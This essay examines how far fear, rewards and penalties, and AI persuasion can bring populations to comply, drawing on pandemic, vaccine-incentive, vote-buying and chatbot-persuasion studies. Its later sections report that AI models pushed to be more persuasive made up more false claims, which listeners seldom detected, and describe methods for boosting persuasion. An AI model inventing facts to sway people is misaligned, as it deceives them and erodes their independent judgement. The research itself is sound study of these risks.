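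The orders did have some effect. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%, so the orders were more effective at redirecting customers than at keeping them at home. Chicago Booth also reports that Syverson cautioned against concluding from the results that sweeping lockdowns are ineffective. These orders were American, and they may have had a larger effect in countries that enforced theirs much more harshly.

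### How long the caution lasted

The months after the first shock matter more to a claim of control than the shock itself. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) tracked adherence from March to December 2020, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone-location data from 124. It adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point because governments kept changing them.

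In the surveys, physical distancing began at an average of 4.24 on a five-point scale and had fallen by 15% five to six months later. The phone data showed a steeper decline, with adherence falling by about 45% from its initial level, as measured by time spent at home and visits to shops and leisure venues. Between 15% and 19% of that decline was reversed in the autumn. Mask wearing, by contrast, rose by a full point on the five-point scale over about eight months.

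Falling danger explains part of the decline. When Petherick and colleagues allowed for the trend in deaths, internet searches about COVID and the temperature, the drop in the phone data shrank from about 45% to about 35%, and the autumn recovery shrank too. Financial hardship is a less convincing explanation, since adherence fell more in rich countries than in poor ones. Police may also have changed how strictly they enforced the rules, but the researchers could not measure this.

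Weariness probably contributed. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* includes an experiment on 1,584 people in which making participants feel demotivated lowered their intention to follow health advice. But adherence does not always fall. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study of 20,475 people, found that support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic between December 2020 and March 2022, while reported adherence stayed mostly stable. The study began nine months into the pandemic, so it may have missed the early fall in adherence that Petherick and colleagues recorded.

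Adherence fell less in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted. Visits to shops and leisure venues in those countries peaked at 15 percentage points above the initial level, after adjusting for the rules, compared with 24 points in low-trust countries. Trust in institutions such as the civil service and the courts was only weakly related to how fast adherence fell. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people keep up a difficult sacrifice when they expect strangers to do the same, and that trust in the authorities is not enough to sustain it.

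### Fear of a punisher

A government that wants to silence its opponents needs them to do nothing, which is easier to bring about than action. The defensive reaction that Witte called fear control makes a health campaign fail, but it helps a ruler who wants people to stay at home on the day of a protest.

The political scientist Lauren Young tested whether fear by itself has this effect in *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018). She recruited 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe and randomly assigned some to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and others to a neutral one. She then measured their willingness to dissent, using both hypothetical questions and a real choice. Young's *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* reports that the fear exercise reduced dissent in the real choice by 14 to 23%. If that is a proportional fall, 50 dissenters in every 100 people would become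 about 40.

The exercise also made people more pessimistic about the risks and prospects of dissent and less willing to take risks. Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that fear can suppress dissent without any change in the actual danger. But the evidence covers only the immediate effect of a mild fear, and Young's participants already had a repressive government to be afraid of. Outside the experiment, their self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to cope, predicted dissent better than their access to communication technology or the strength of their attachment to the opposition did. A government could therefore gain from making people feel helpless as well as afraid.

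Real repression can have the opposite effect. *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty* (LeBas) reports on a study that questioned the same Zimbabweans repeatedly around the 2018 election and compared how intentions changed among people who had been exposed to repression and people who had not. Exposure to repression made people more inclined to dissent, and so did exposure to other people's dissent.

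The two findings are compatible. Young's exercise isolated fear, whereas a real crackdown may also make people angry and show them that others are resisting. Timing may also matter, since an election that might change the government gives people a reason to take risks. But the election study did not use random assignment, and it measured intentions rather than actions, so it is weaker evidence about cause and about who actually took part in protests.

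### Easily controlled, or reasonably afraid?

These episodes can be read as evidence that a public is easy to control, because frightened people do as they are told. Alternatively, people may be responding to threats they have good reason to believe, and observers may be crediting the authorities with behaviour the threat itself produced. Both readings predict a big response at the height of the alarm, but they differ over what happens afterwards.

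| What happens | If fear makes people easy to control | If people respond to threats they believe |
|---|---|---|
| The threat proves false | They keep complying while the alarming messages continue | They stop once they have checked, and trust the source less next time |
| The threat is real but fades | They keep complying | They relax, and those at least risk relax most |
| The authorities lift the rules while the danger remains | They go back to normal | They change little |

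For fear of a danger, the pandemic evidence mostly supports the second reading. Lifting the orders brought back few customers, and people with chronic illnesses, who had most to fear from the virus, kept up their distancing better than healthier people did. Distancing also fell by more than the death figures can explain, which neither reading predicts. This weakens the claim that fear gives lasting control, because even a deadly threat, combined with legal orders and months of official warnings, did not keep people distancing as much as they had at first.

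Still, much of the compliance lasted. Average distancing in the surveys never fell below about 3.6 out of 5, and mask wearing kept growing through the European summer, when the danger seemed low. Fear may start an easy habit that continues after the fear has gone. That would be more useful to a ruler who wants people to carry an identity card than to one who wants them to stop seeing their friends.

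The 1938 broadcast is the only one of these episodes in which the threat was false, and it lasted a single evening. CBS was not trying to deceive anybody. According to the Library of Congress (2016), the network repeatedly warned listeners that the story was fiction, and most of them knew it. We therefore can't infer from it how well a determined liar would have done, particularly one who also controlled the other stations.

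The best support for the first reading comes from fear of a punisher, since Young's participants became less willing to dissent although nothing about the government had changed. A false threat is also harder to expose when it comes from a punisher. A radio listener could safely check whether Martians had landed, but someone who doubts that the police will arrest protesters can find out only by protesting or watching others protest. A bluff might therefore work for years, with people hiding what they think. Under the second reading, they will speak up once the government can no longer punish them, but neither Zimbabwean study followed people long enough to test this. The election study suggests that if a few people defied the government and went unpunished, others who saw them would become more willing to join in.

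## What rewards and penalties can obtain

Governments and campaigners can also pay people to comply or penalise them for refusing, without having to change their minds. A family that sorts its rubbish only because the council pays it £10 a month has no reason to continue once the money stops, so the council usually has to keep paying. If the family came to believe sorting was worthwhile, it would probably carry on without further prompting.

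Rewards cost more as more people comply, while penalties cost less. If 95 of every 100 households sort their rubbish, a council that pays each of them £10 a month owes £950, whereas one that fines refusers has only five households to pursue. But the fine works only if the council can find those five and make them pay. Most private campaigns lack that power, so they have to rely mainly on rewards.

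Some of the best evidence comes from COVID-19 vaccination, because official registers recorded whether people got vaccinated, not just whether they said they would. Vaccination is a favourable case for inducement, since an injection takes a few minutes and most people wanted one anyway.

### A payment of $24

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49, each contacted as the vaccine became available to their age group. The researchers offered one group 200 kronor, about $24, for having a first dose within 30 days, then checked the national records. In that group 75.6% got vaccinated in time, compared with 71.6% of the control group.

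Three other groups did short exercises. One group listed four people their own vaccination would help, another wrote arguments that might convince somebody else, and the third took a quiz about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. Together these exercises raised uptake by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Writing arguments raised the share of people who intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but it had no clear effect on how many did. In the control group, 83.2% said they would get vaccinated within 30 days, but only 71.6% did.

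Each additional vaccination cost far more than $24, because everyone who got the offer and was vaccinated collected the payment. For every 1,000 people offered the money, 756 had the vaccine, at a total cost of $18,144. About 716 of them would have had it anyway, so the money bought 40 additional vaccinations at roughly $454 each. The margin of error on the 4-point effect is about 3 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $270 to $1,700, before administrative costs. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that society doesn't lose this money, because it passes from the government to citizens. But whoever runs the campaign still has to find it, and offering $24 to ten million adults would cost about $181 million.

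The cost of each additional vaccination depends heavily on how many people would get vaccinated without being paid. The table assumes the offer always adds 4 points.

| Vaccinated without payment | Vaccinated with payment | Paid out per 100 people | Cost per additional vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | $216 | $54 |
| 40% | 44% | $1,056 | $264 |
| 71.6% (Sweden) | 75.6% | $1,814 | $454 |
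| 90% | 94% | $2,256 | $564 |

The assumption is least plausible in the first row, which makes compliance with unpopular requests look cheap. If only 5% of people would do something unpaid, most of the others probably have a reason to refuse, and $24 may not overcome it.

### Lotteries, larger sums and certificates

Lotteries avoid the expense of paying everybody. *Association Between Statewide COVID-19 Lottery Announcements and Vaccinations* (Dave, Friedson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 19 American states had announced large cash draws for vaccinated residents by 1 July 2021. Vaccinations across the country had already fallen from 3.6 million a day in early April to fewer than 2 million in early May. Anyone who simply compared a state's vaccinations before and after its announcement would therefore mistake the national decline for an effect of the lottery.

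Ohio's lottery, Vax-a-Million, gave five people $1 million each, and researchers disagree about whether it worked. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* describes one study in which vaccination fell further in Ohio than in the rest of the country after the lottery began. Another study compared Ohio with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble it, and estimated that the lottery had persuaded 82,000 more people to get vaccinated. The review gives this as 1.5% of Ohioans, but it is about 0.7% of the state's 11.8 million people. If the estimate is right, the prizes cost about $61 per additional vaccination, far less than the Swedish payments, because the total prize money is the same no matter how many people would have been vaccinated anyway. The review also reports that vaccination fell across the country between April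 and July 2021, whether or not a state offered money or a lottery.

Paying more does not necessarily win over people who firmly object. *Payments and freedoms* (Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch, 2022) asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would have the vaccine for various sums up to €10,000. Willingness rose with the amount, but the increase was statistically significant only at €3,250 or more. The payments were hypothetical, and people may demand more in a survey than they would accept in reality. The survey also took place in April 2021, when many unvaccinated Germans were still waiting their turn, so the sample was not limited to committed refusers.

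*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire*, a review of payments, certificates and mandates, reports that money has more effect on undecided people than on hesitant ones. The most hesitant, who trust the health system little and play down the disease, said no sum would change their minds, though some of them might give way if actually offered cash. But a campaign that pays for compliance will tend to win over the people who were closest to agreeing, and the claim of control is about the people who would otherwise refuse.

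Certificates and mandates penalize people who refuse vaccination. Under a certificate scheme, people need proof of vaccination, or sometimes a recent negative test, to enter places such as restaurants. A mandate requires vaccination outright, for example as a condition of keeping a job. Sprengholz and colleagues found that offering freedoms to the vaccinated did not affect intentions to get vaccinated, but a negative test would have given people the same freedoms. The threat of losing a job is a much stronger incentive. *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy*, a review of recent research, attributes a significant rise in vaccination in Germany to a combination of incentives and restrictive laws for the unvaccinated.

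This doesn't show how many vaccinations the rules produced. A national rule usually applies to everyone at once, leaving no comparable group without it. As with the stay-at-home orders of 2020, fear of infection may also explain part of any change. A serious penalty plausibly gets more compliance than $24 does, but how much more is uncertain. A rise in vaccinations after a mandate also doesn't show that anyone came to approve of the vaccine.

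### Whether payment weakens other motives

An inducement can do harm by displacing a better reason for acting, an effect researchers call crowding out. People who saw vaccination as a duty to others might start to see it as a job and expect a fee next time. They might also wonder whether a vaccine is safe if people have to be paid to take it. The philosopher Michael Sandel has warned that payment "erodes people's sense of obligation".

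Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed up the Swedish trial to look for such effects. People who had been eligible for $24 for their first dose were no less likely to have an unpaid second dose or to report having a third. The payment did not have to be repeated here, although it is easier to get people to finish a course of vaccination than to make a new sacrifice.

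In surveys, the offer made no detectable difference to people's sense of moral duty, their trust in vaccine providers, their belief that the vaccine was safe or whether they felt forced. Schneider and colleagues could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations on every measure. A second study, of 3,062 Americans, also found no harm from telling people that their state was paying for vaccinations.

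These results fit the idea that money can change what people do without changing their opinions, but they don't prove it for the people whose behaviour changed. The offer changed the behaviour of only about 4 in every 100 people. Even if each of those four had become more favourable to vaccines by one standard deviation, the group's average would have risen by 0.04 standard deviations, too little for the surveys to detect. The surveys are better evidence against crowding out, because that could have affected everyone who got the offer.

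A larger trial found a negative side effect that the Swedish design would have missed. In *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) studied all 41,548 adults in a mid-sized German city. The money had no direct effect on whether recipients got a first dose, a second dose or a booster. But people who lived with a recipient were significantly less likely to get a booster than people in the control group. They may have resented missing out, or taken the payment as a sign that the booster wasn't worth having for its own sake.

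The two trials' results are compatible, because the Swedish researchers followed the people who got the offer and not their families. Still, it is odd that an offer would discourage a recipient's relatives when it made no difference to the recipient, and that result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general rule. The evidence so far is against the strong claim that payment routinely destroys other motives, but payments to some people may still discourage others.

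### Buying votes

A clinic can confirm that somebody has had an injection, but a secret ballot prevents a vote buyer from confirming how somebody voted. A voter can take the money and still support the other side. Paying after the vote doesn't solve this, because any voter could claim to have kept the bargain. Paying people to turn up or stay at home is easier, because others can see whether they go to the polling station.

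Money can still affect elections. *Is Vote Buying Effective* (Vicente, 2014) reports a field experiment during an election in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa. Vicente arranged a campaign against vote buying and compared people and places that received it with others that did not. The campaign reduced the influence of money, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent, which suggests that bribes had been bringing people to the polls and helping challengers. The evidence is indirect, though, because a campaign about corruption could also put people off voting.

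Such effects do not appear everywhere. *Do gifts buy votes* used surveys from 37 elections in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and found that gifts were associated with higher turnout in only 11. The gifts could have given a party a visible advantage in very few of the elections. These are correlations, so they could hide a real effect if parties concentrated their gifts where they expected low turnout. Still, they show that widespread vote buying is poor evidence that it works.

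Ballot secrecy protects voters fully only if they believe their votes are secret. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* reports an American survey in which almost a quarter of people who had voted in person were not sure that their ballot was free of identifying information. Many thought that elected officials could find out how they had voted. A bribe or threat might therefore work on a voter who wrongly thinks the person behind it can check how they voted.

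### Whether cash transfers win votes

A government can also hope for gratitude. Conditional cash transfers are regular payments to poor families that send their children to school or attend health checks. Recipients don't have to vote for the party in power, but many might choose to.

Mexico's programme, Progresa, produced the best-known dispute. It enrolled some randomly selected villages earlier than others. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior* (De La O, 2013) found that early enrolment raised turnout and the incumbent party's vote share in the 2000 presidential election. The opposition's share did not fall, which suggested that the money had mobilised supporters rather than converted opponents. But *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects* (Imai, King and Velasco Rivera, 2020) reanalysed the experiment with corrected data and found no effect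 on support for the incumbent. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera also found no such effect in their own very large experiment on another policy.

A Honduran experiment suggests that the timing of payments may matter more than their total. Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (2016), in *Voter Response to Peak and End Transfers*, studied 816 poor villages that all received transfers before the 2013 presidential election. Poor households in 300 randomly chosen villages received large catch-up payments. In 150 of these villages, the government agency rushed the payments out just before a follow-up survey, while in the other 150 the researchers had held back all transfers until the survey was over. Turnout was more than 2 percentage points higher in the 300 villages than in the remaining 516, and the ruling party's vote share was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher. Half of the 300 had received about as much money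 in total as the comparison villages, so the size of the largest and latest payments probably made the difference.

Galiani and colleagues think this could explain why the Mexican study found no effect. The villages that joined Progresa late had been receiving money for three to eight months by election day, so voters in both groups had recent payments to remember. However, an earlier study that compared Mexican communities just above and just below the programme's eligibility cut-off also found no effect, even though its comparison communities had received nothing.

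On balance, government transfers probably win some votes. *Do anti-poverty policies sway voters* (Araújo 2021) combined 35 estimates from ten studies in Latin America and Asia and found a positive average effect, but the size varies enormously. *The local electoral impacts of conditional cash transfers* (Labonne 2012) estimated that transfers in the Philippines gave local incumbents a 26-percentage-point advantage in places with competitive politics, which is very different from the Honduran figures. In Uganda, by contrast, Galiani and colleagues note that people who benefited from a successful enterprise programme became more likely to support the opposition, perhaps because they no longer depended on political patrons.

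Even a successful transfer can be an expensive way to win votes. *When populists deliver on their promises* estimates that each $100 per resident in yearly payments raised the Polish ruling party's vote share by nearly 2 percentage points. In a town of 1,000 residents where 500 people vote, that means spending $100,000 a year for about ten votes, or about $10,000 a vote. The party was also giving families something they wanted. If families voted for the party because they expected the payments to continue, they were judging its record as voters normally do, which is hard to describe as control.

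Money seems to have much less political effect when it doesn't come from the government. In an American experiment, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the extra $34,200 per person had no effect on political participation and left party loyalties and policy views largely unchanged. Recipients did become more favourable to their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that the money may have put them in a better mood. Nobody asked recipients to change their views in return for the money, so the experiment tests the effect of being better off, not of a bribe.

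### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Payment can also get people to pay attention to a message, which may then persuade them. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested this on regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, a rival channel that was much more critical of President Trump. Of the people they contacted, 763 said they would watch CNN for money. The researchers randomly chose 304 of them and offered them $15 an hour to do so for four weeks in September 2020.

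To earn the money, participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes they had signed up to watch. They answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly, according to Picot's interview with the researchers in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, so most were evidently watching. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, enough to earn up to about $350 each over the month.

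Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group differed from the unpaid group on many subjects that only CNN had covered or that CNN and Fox had covered differently. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the CNN group were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police if Joe Biden became president, and 11 points less likely to rank containing violent protesters above dealing with the coronavirus. They also became more supportive of voting by post and more doubtful that Fox would report anything bad about Trump.

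Deeper loyalties changed much less. Ratings of Trump fell by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the experiment had no visible effect on how people voted that November. Party identification and general attitudes to race, climate change and policing did not change. Participants thought worse of Fox but no better of CNN.

Most participants then went back to Fox, and two months later the changes had largely faded. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to the return to old viewing habits, in a passage quoted by News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to keep watching CNN or stop, and a presidential election had taken place in the meantime. They could also easily have missed a lasting effect of 3 or 4 points, because the margin of error on a simple difference in percentages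 is about 7 points with groups of 304 and 459 people, the sizes given in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

The experiment gives some support to worries about persuasive technology. A modest payment got committed partisans to listen to a source they distrusted, and they believed some of what they heard. Reach was the chatbot's main limit in the tram vote example, and in this experiment money extended reach. But all 763 participants had already said they were willing to watch, so the results don't show how many other Fox viewers would have accepted $15 an hour. The results also suggest that a campaigner may have to keep paying people to watch if the new opinions are to last.

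### What AI could make cheaper

None of these studies used AI to offer or manage the payments, so they show where the costs lie but not how far AI would cut them. The largest potential saving is in targeting. If the Swedish researchers could have paid only the people who would not get vaccinated otherwise, each additional vaccination would have cost $24 instead of $454. But the payment raised uptake by similar amounts among people with different incomes, education and employment, so an AI could not have used those facts to predict whom the money would sway. It could have saved some money by concentrating on groups with low vaccination rates. If people learned that only the reluctant got paid, though, some would pretend to be reluctant.

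Bargaining with each person might also save money, since the German survey suggests that people's prices differ widely. An AI could negotiate with millions of people, but none of these studies tested whether it would get them to accept less.

Checking compliance was already cheap where reliable records existed. Campos-Mercade and colleagues used Sweden's vaccination register, and Broockman and Kalla used short quizzes. AI could write and mark such quizzes for a much larger audience. A vote buyer could not use AI to find out how someone had marked a properly secret ballot, though AI might convince some voters that the buyer could.

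## How persuasive AI is when people are listening

Broockman and Kalla had to pay Fox News viewers to watch CNN, and most experiments on AI persuasion likewise pay people to talk to a chatbot. These experiments therefore measure acceptance, the second link in the chain from message to control, among people who are already paying attention. AI is very persuasive under those conditions. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moves opinion on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and AI has beaten champion debaters in typed conversation.

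### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives the sample as nearly 77,000 participants, but that figure counts twice anyone who took part in two of the three experiments.

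Participants rated how far they agreed with a political position, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models. The researchers had told the models to win participants over to the position. The positions covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. On average, people who talked to a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points. These are points on the agreement scale, like the average ratings in the tram example, although Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points.

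Conversations with a model were about 50% more persuasive than messages it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The conversations also took longer and gave people more to read, so the gain may not come from the interaction itself.

The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models:

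| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times the computing power (projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Telling models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychological strategies did worse than this basic instruction, including appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

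Persuasion training is a form of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain in persuasiveness.

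Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This counts against the idea that only those who control the largest models could control the most persuasive ones.

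To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the team looked at the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions and training should have worked best. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. That is a very large effect for one conversation, but a 26-point shift would take someone who began at 20 out of 100 only to 46, still slightly against the policy.

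### Voters in three countries

People may be easier to persuade on a policy they have rarely thought about than on their choice of president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could shift support for presidential candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that when the chatbots talked about policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

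About 34% of the American effect remained 41 days later, according to the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. If that share applied to the largest shift, about 1.3 of the 3.9 points remained.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, chatbots shifted support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

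Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot could add little. One referee thought differences in study design might also have contributed. Lin and colleagues' explanation fits other evidence from the same project, which found that people more involved in politics were persuaded less. If it is right, AI is least persuasive on the choices people know best, and results about obscure policies will overstate how much AI could change strong political loyalties.

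The researchers also asked people how they would vote. In the United States, the chatbots shifted stated vote choice by about 2 percentage points. In Canada and Poland, the shift was roughly 10 percentage points among people who had favoured the other candidate. Nobody knows whether any participants voted differently, because the researchers explained the experiment to them before election day to avoid influencing the result.

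### Against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled humans could persuade willing listeners as well as AI could. They had AI and human persuaders compete to change people's opinions on ten British policies in typed conversations, without telling them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

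| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the ten policies, and the best of them could win £1,000. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

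The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 members of the public, tournament winners and debaters, in case the averages hid a few people who were as persuasive as the AI. None of these estimates was above the AI's average.

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

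Limiting the AI to human speed and message length did more to close the gap. A debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points, so its arguments were not detectably better than theirs.

The experiments' rules may have widened the gap between the AI and the human persuaders. The humans could not paste in prepared text, as a campaign worker might, or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The experiments therefore can't show whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend, a doctor, a priest or a doorstep canvasser.

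### Pennies for charity

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Others had talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The rest had chatted about something else.

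The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. That supports the researchers' statement that the AI was more than three times as effective. But the multiple is very uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 2 to 12 pence. The 15-pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a range of 11 to 18 pence.

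An obvious objection is that participants were giving away only part of a pound that they had just received. When AppcoUK raised money for the charity outside the study, donors gave about £36.50 on average. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that AI may be more or less persuasive when people have more to lose. In other experiments AI has persuaded people to sign real petitions, but signing also requires little sacrifice.

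Despite this objection, the result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on an opinion scale. That might be enough for a campaign that wants small favours from many people. But controlling a society would require people to accept serious sacrifices, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

Both of Hackenburg's teams explain AI's persuasiveness in much the same way. A chatbot can almost instantly produce many relevant claims that someone could in principle check, such as that rents rose by 8% last year. Several kinds of evidence support this explanation, but each kind has a weakness.

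In the experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation. Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but because the comparison covered only eight sets of instructions, the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

The contest with experts gives stronger support. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive. That is less than 0.2 points per lost claim, which suggests that each extra claim adds less than the one before. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

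Because people had to wait a minute and a half for each short reply from the slowed-down AI, they also enjoyed these conversations less and felt less understood. But their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much, which is what the explanation predicts.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence, and those chatbots were much less persuasive. But the *Peer Review File* shows that the same instructions also banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing facts from that of removing reasoned argument.

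In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the instructions that had worked best in the experiments on 707 issues, which were to use facts. Three of the models became slightly more persuasive, by amounts that could be due to chance, but GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, its effect falling from 17 to 13 percentage points. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked. That would explain why the instructions helped three of the models so little, but not why they made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

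It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a given listener. People might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. This last possibility comes closest to manipulation, because nobody can properly examine 37 claims in 15 minutes.

### Whether the claims have to be true

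Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models on 707 issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the models' 466,769 claims to be accurate. But most of the changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

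David Rand, a senior researcher on both this study and the one on voters, suggests that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to Waldron. On this view, the errors are a by-product and do not make the chatbot more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes Rand as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

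The evidence mostly suggests that making more inaccurate claims does not make a chatbot more persuasive. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims but were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use made-up information, and it did not become more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

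False claims don't seem to put people off either. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener suspected them of making things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Someone who wanted to mislead the public would therefore gain little from lying itself, but would also lose little by it within a single conversation. These experiments were too short to show whether people would go on trusting a chatbot that repeatedly misled them.

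### Does it help to know the listener?

Many fears about AI persuasion concern personalisation, in which a machine could use your age, politics and worries to find the argument that works on you. In the experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments. They told models what participants thought and why, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and used those details to select the most promising replies. Some versions included nine further facts about each person, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added an average of 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

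Other experiments also found that tailoring messages to each person added little. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to use arguments that would appeal to voters in general, and these chatbots were about as persuasive as those that adapted to each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a single generic message with tailored messages and interactive conversations. All of them changed people's attitudes, but neither tailoring nor interaction did much better than the generic message.

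Argyle and colleagues' result on tailoring therefore agrees with the larger study, but their result on conversation does not. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since a smaller experiment can easily miss an advantage of 3 points and is almost certain to miss one of 0.4.

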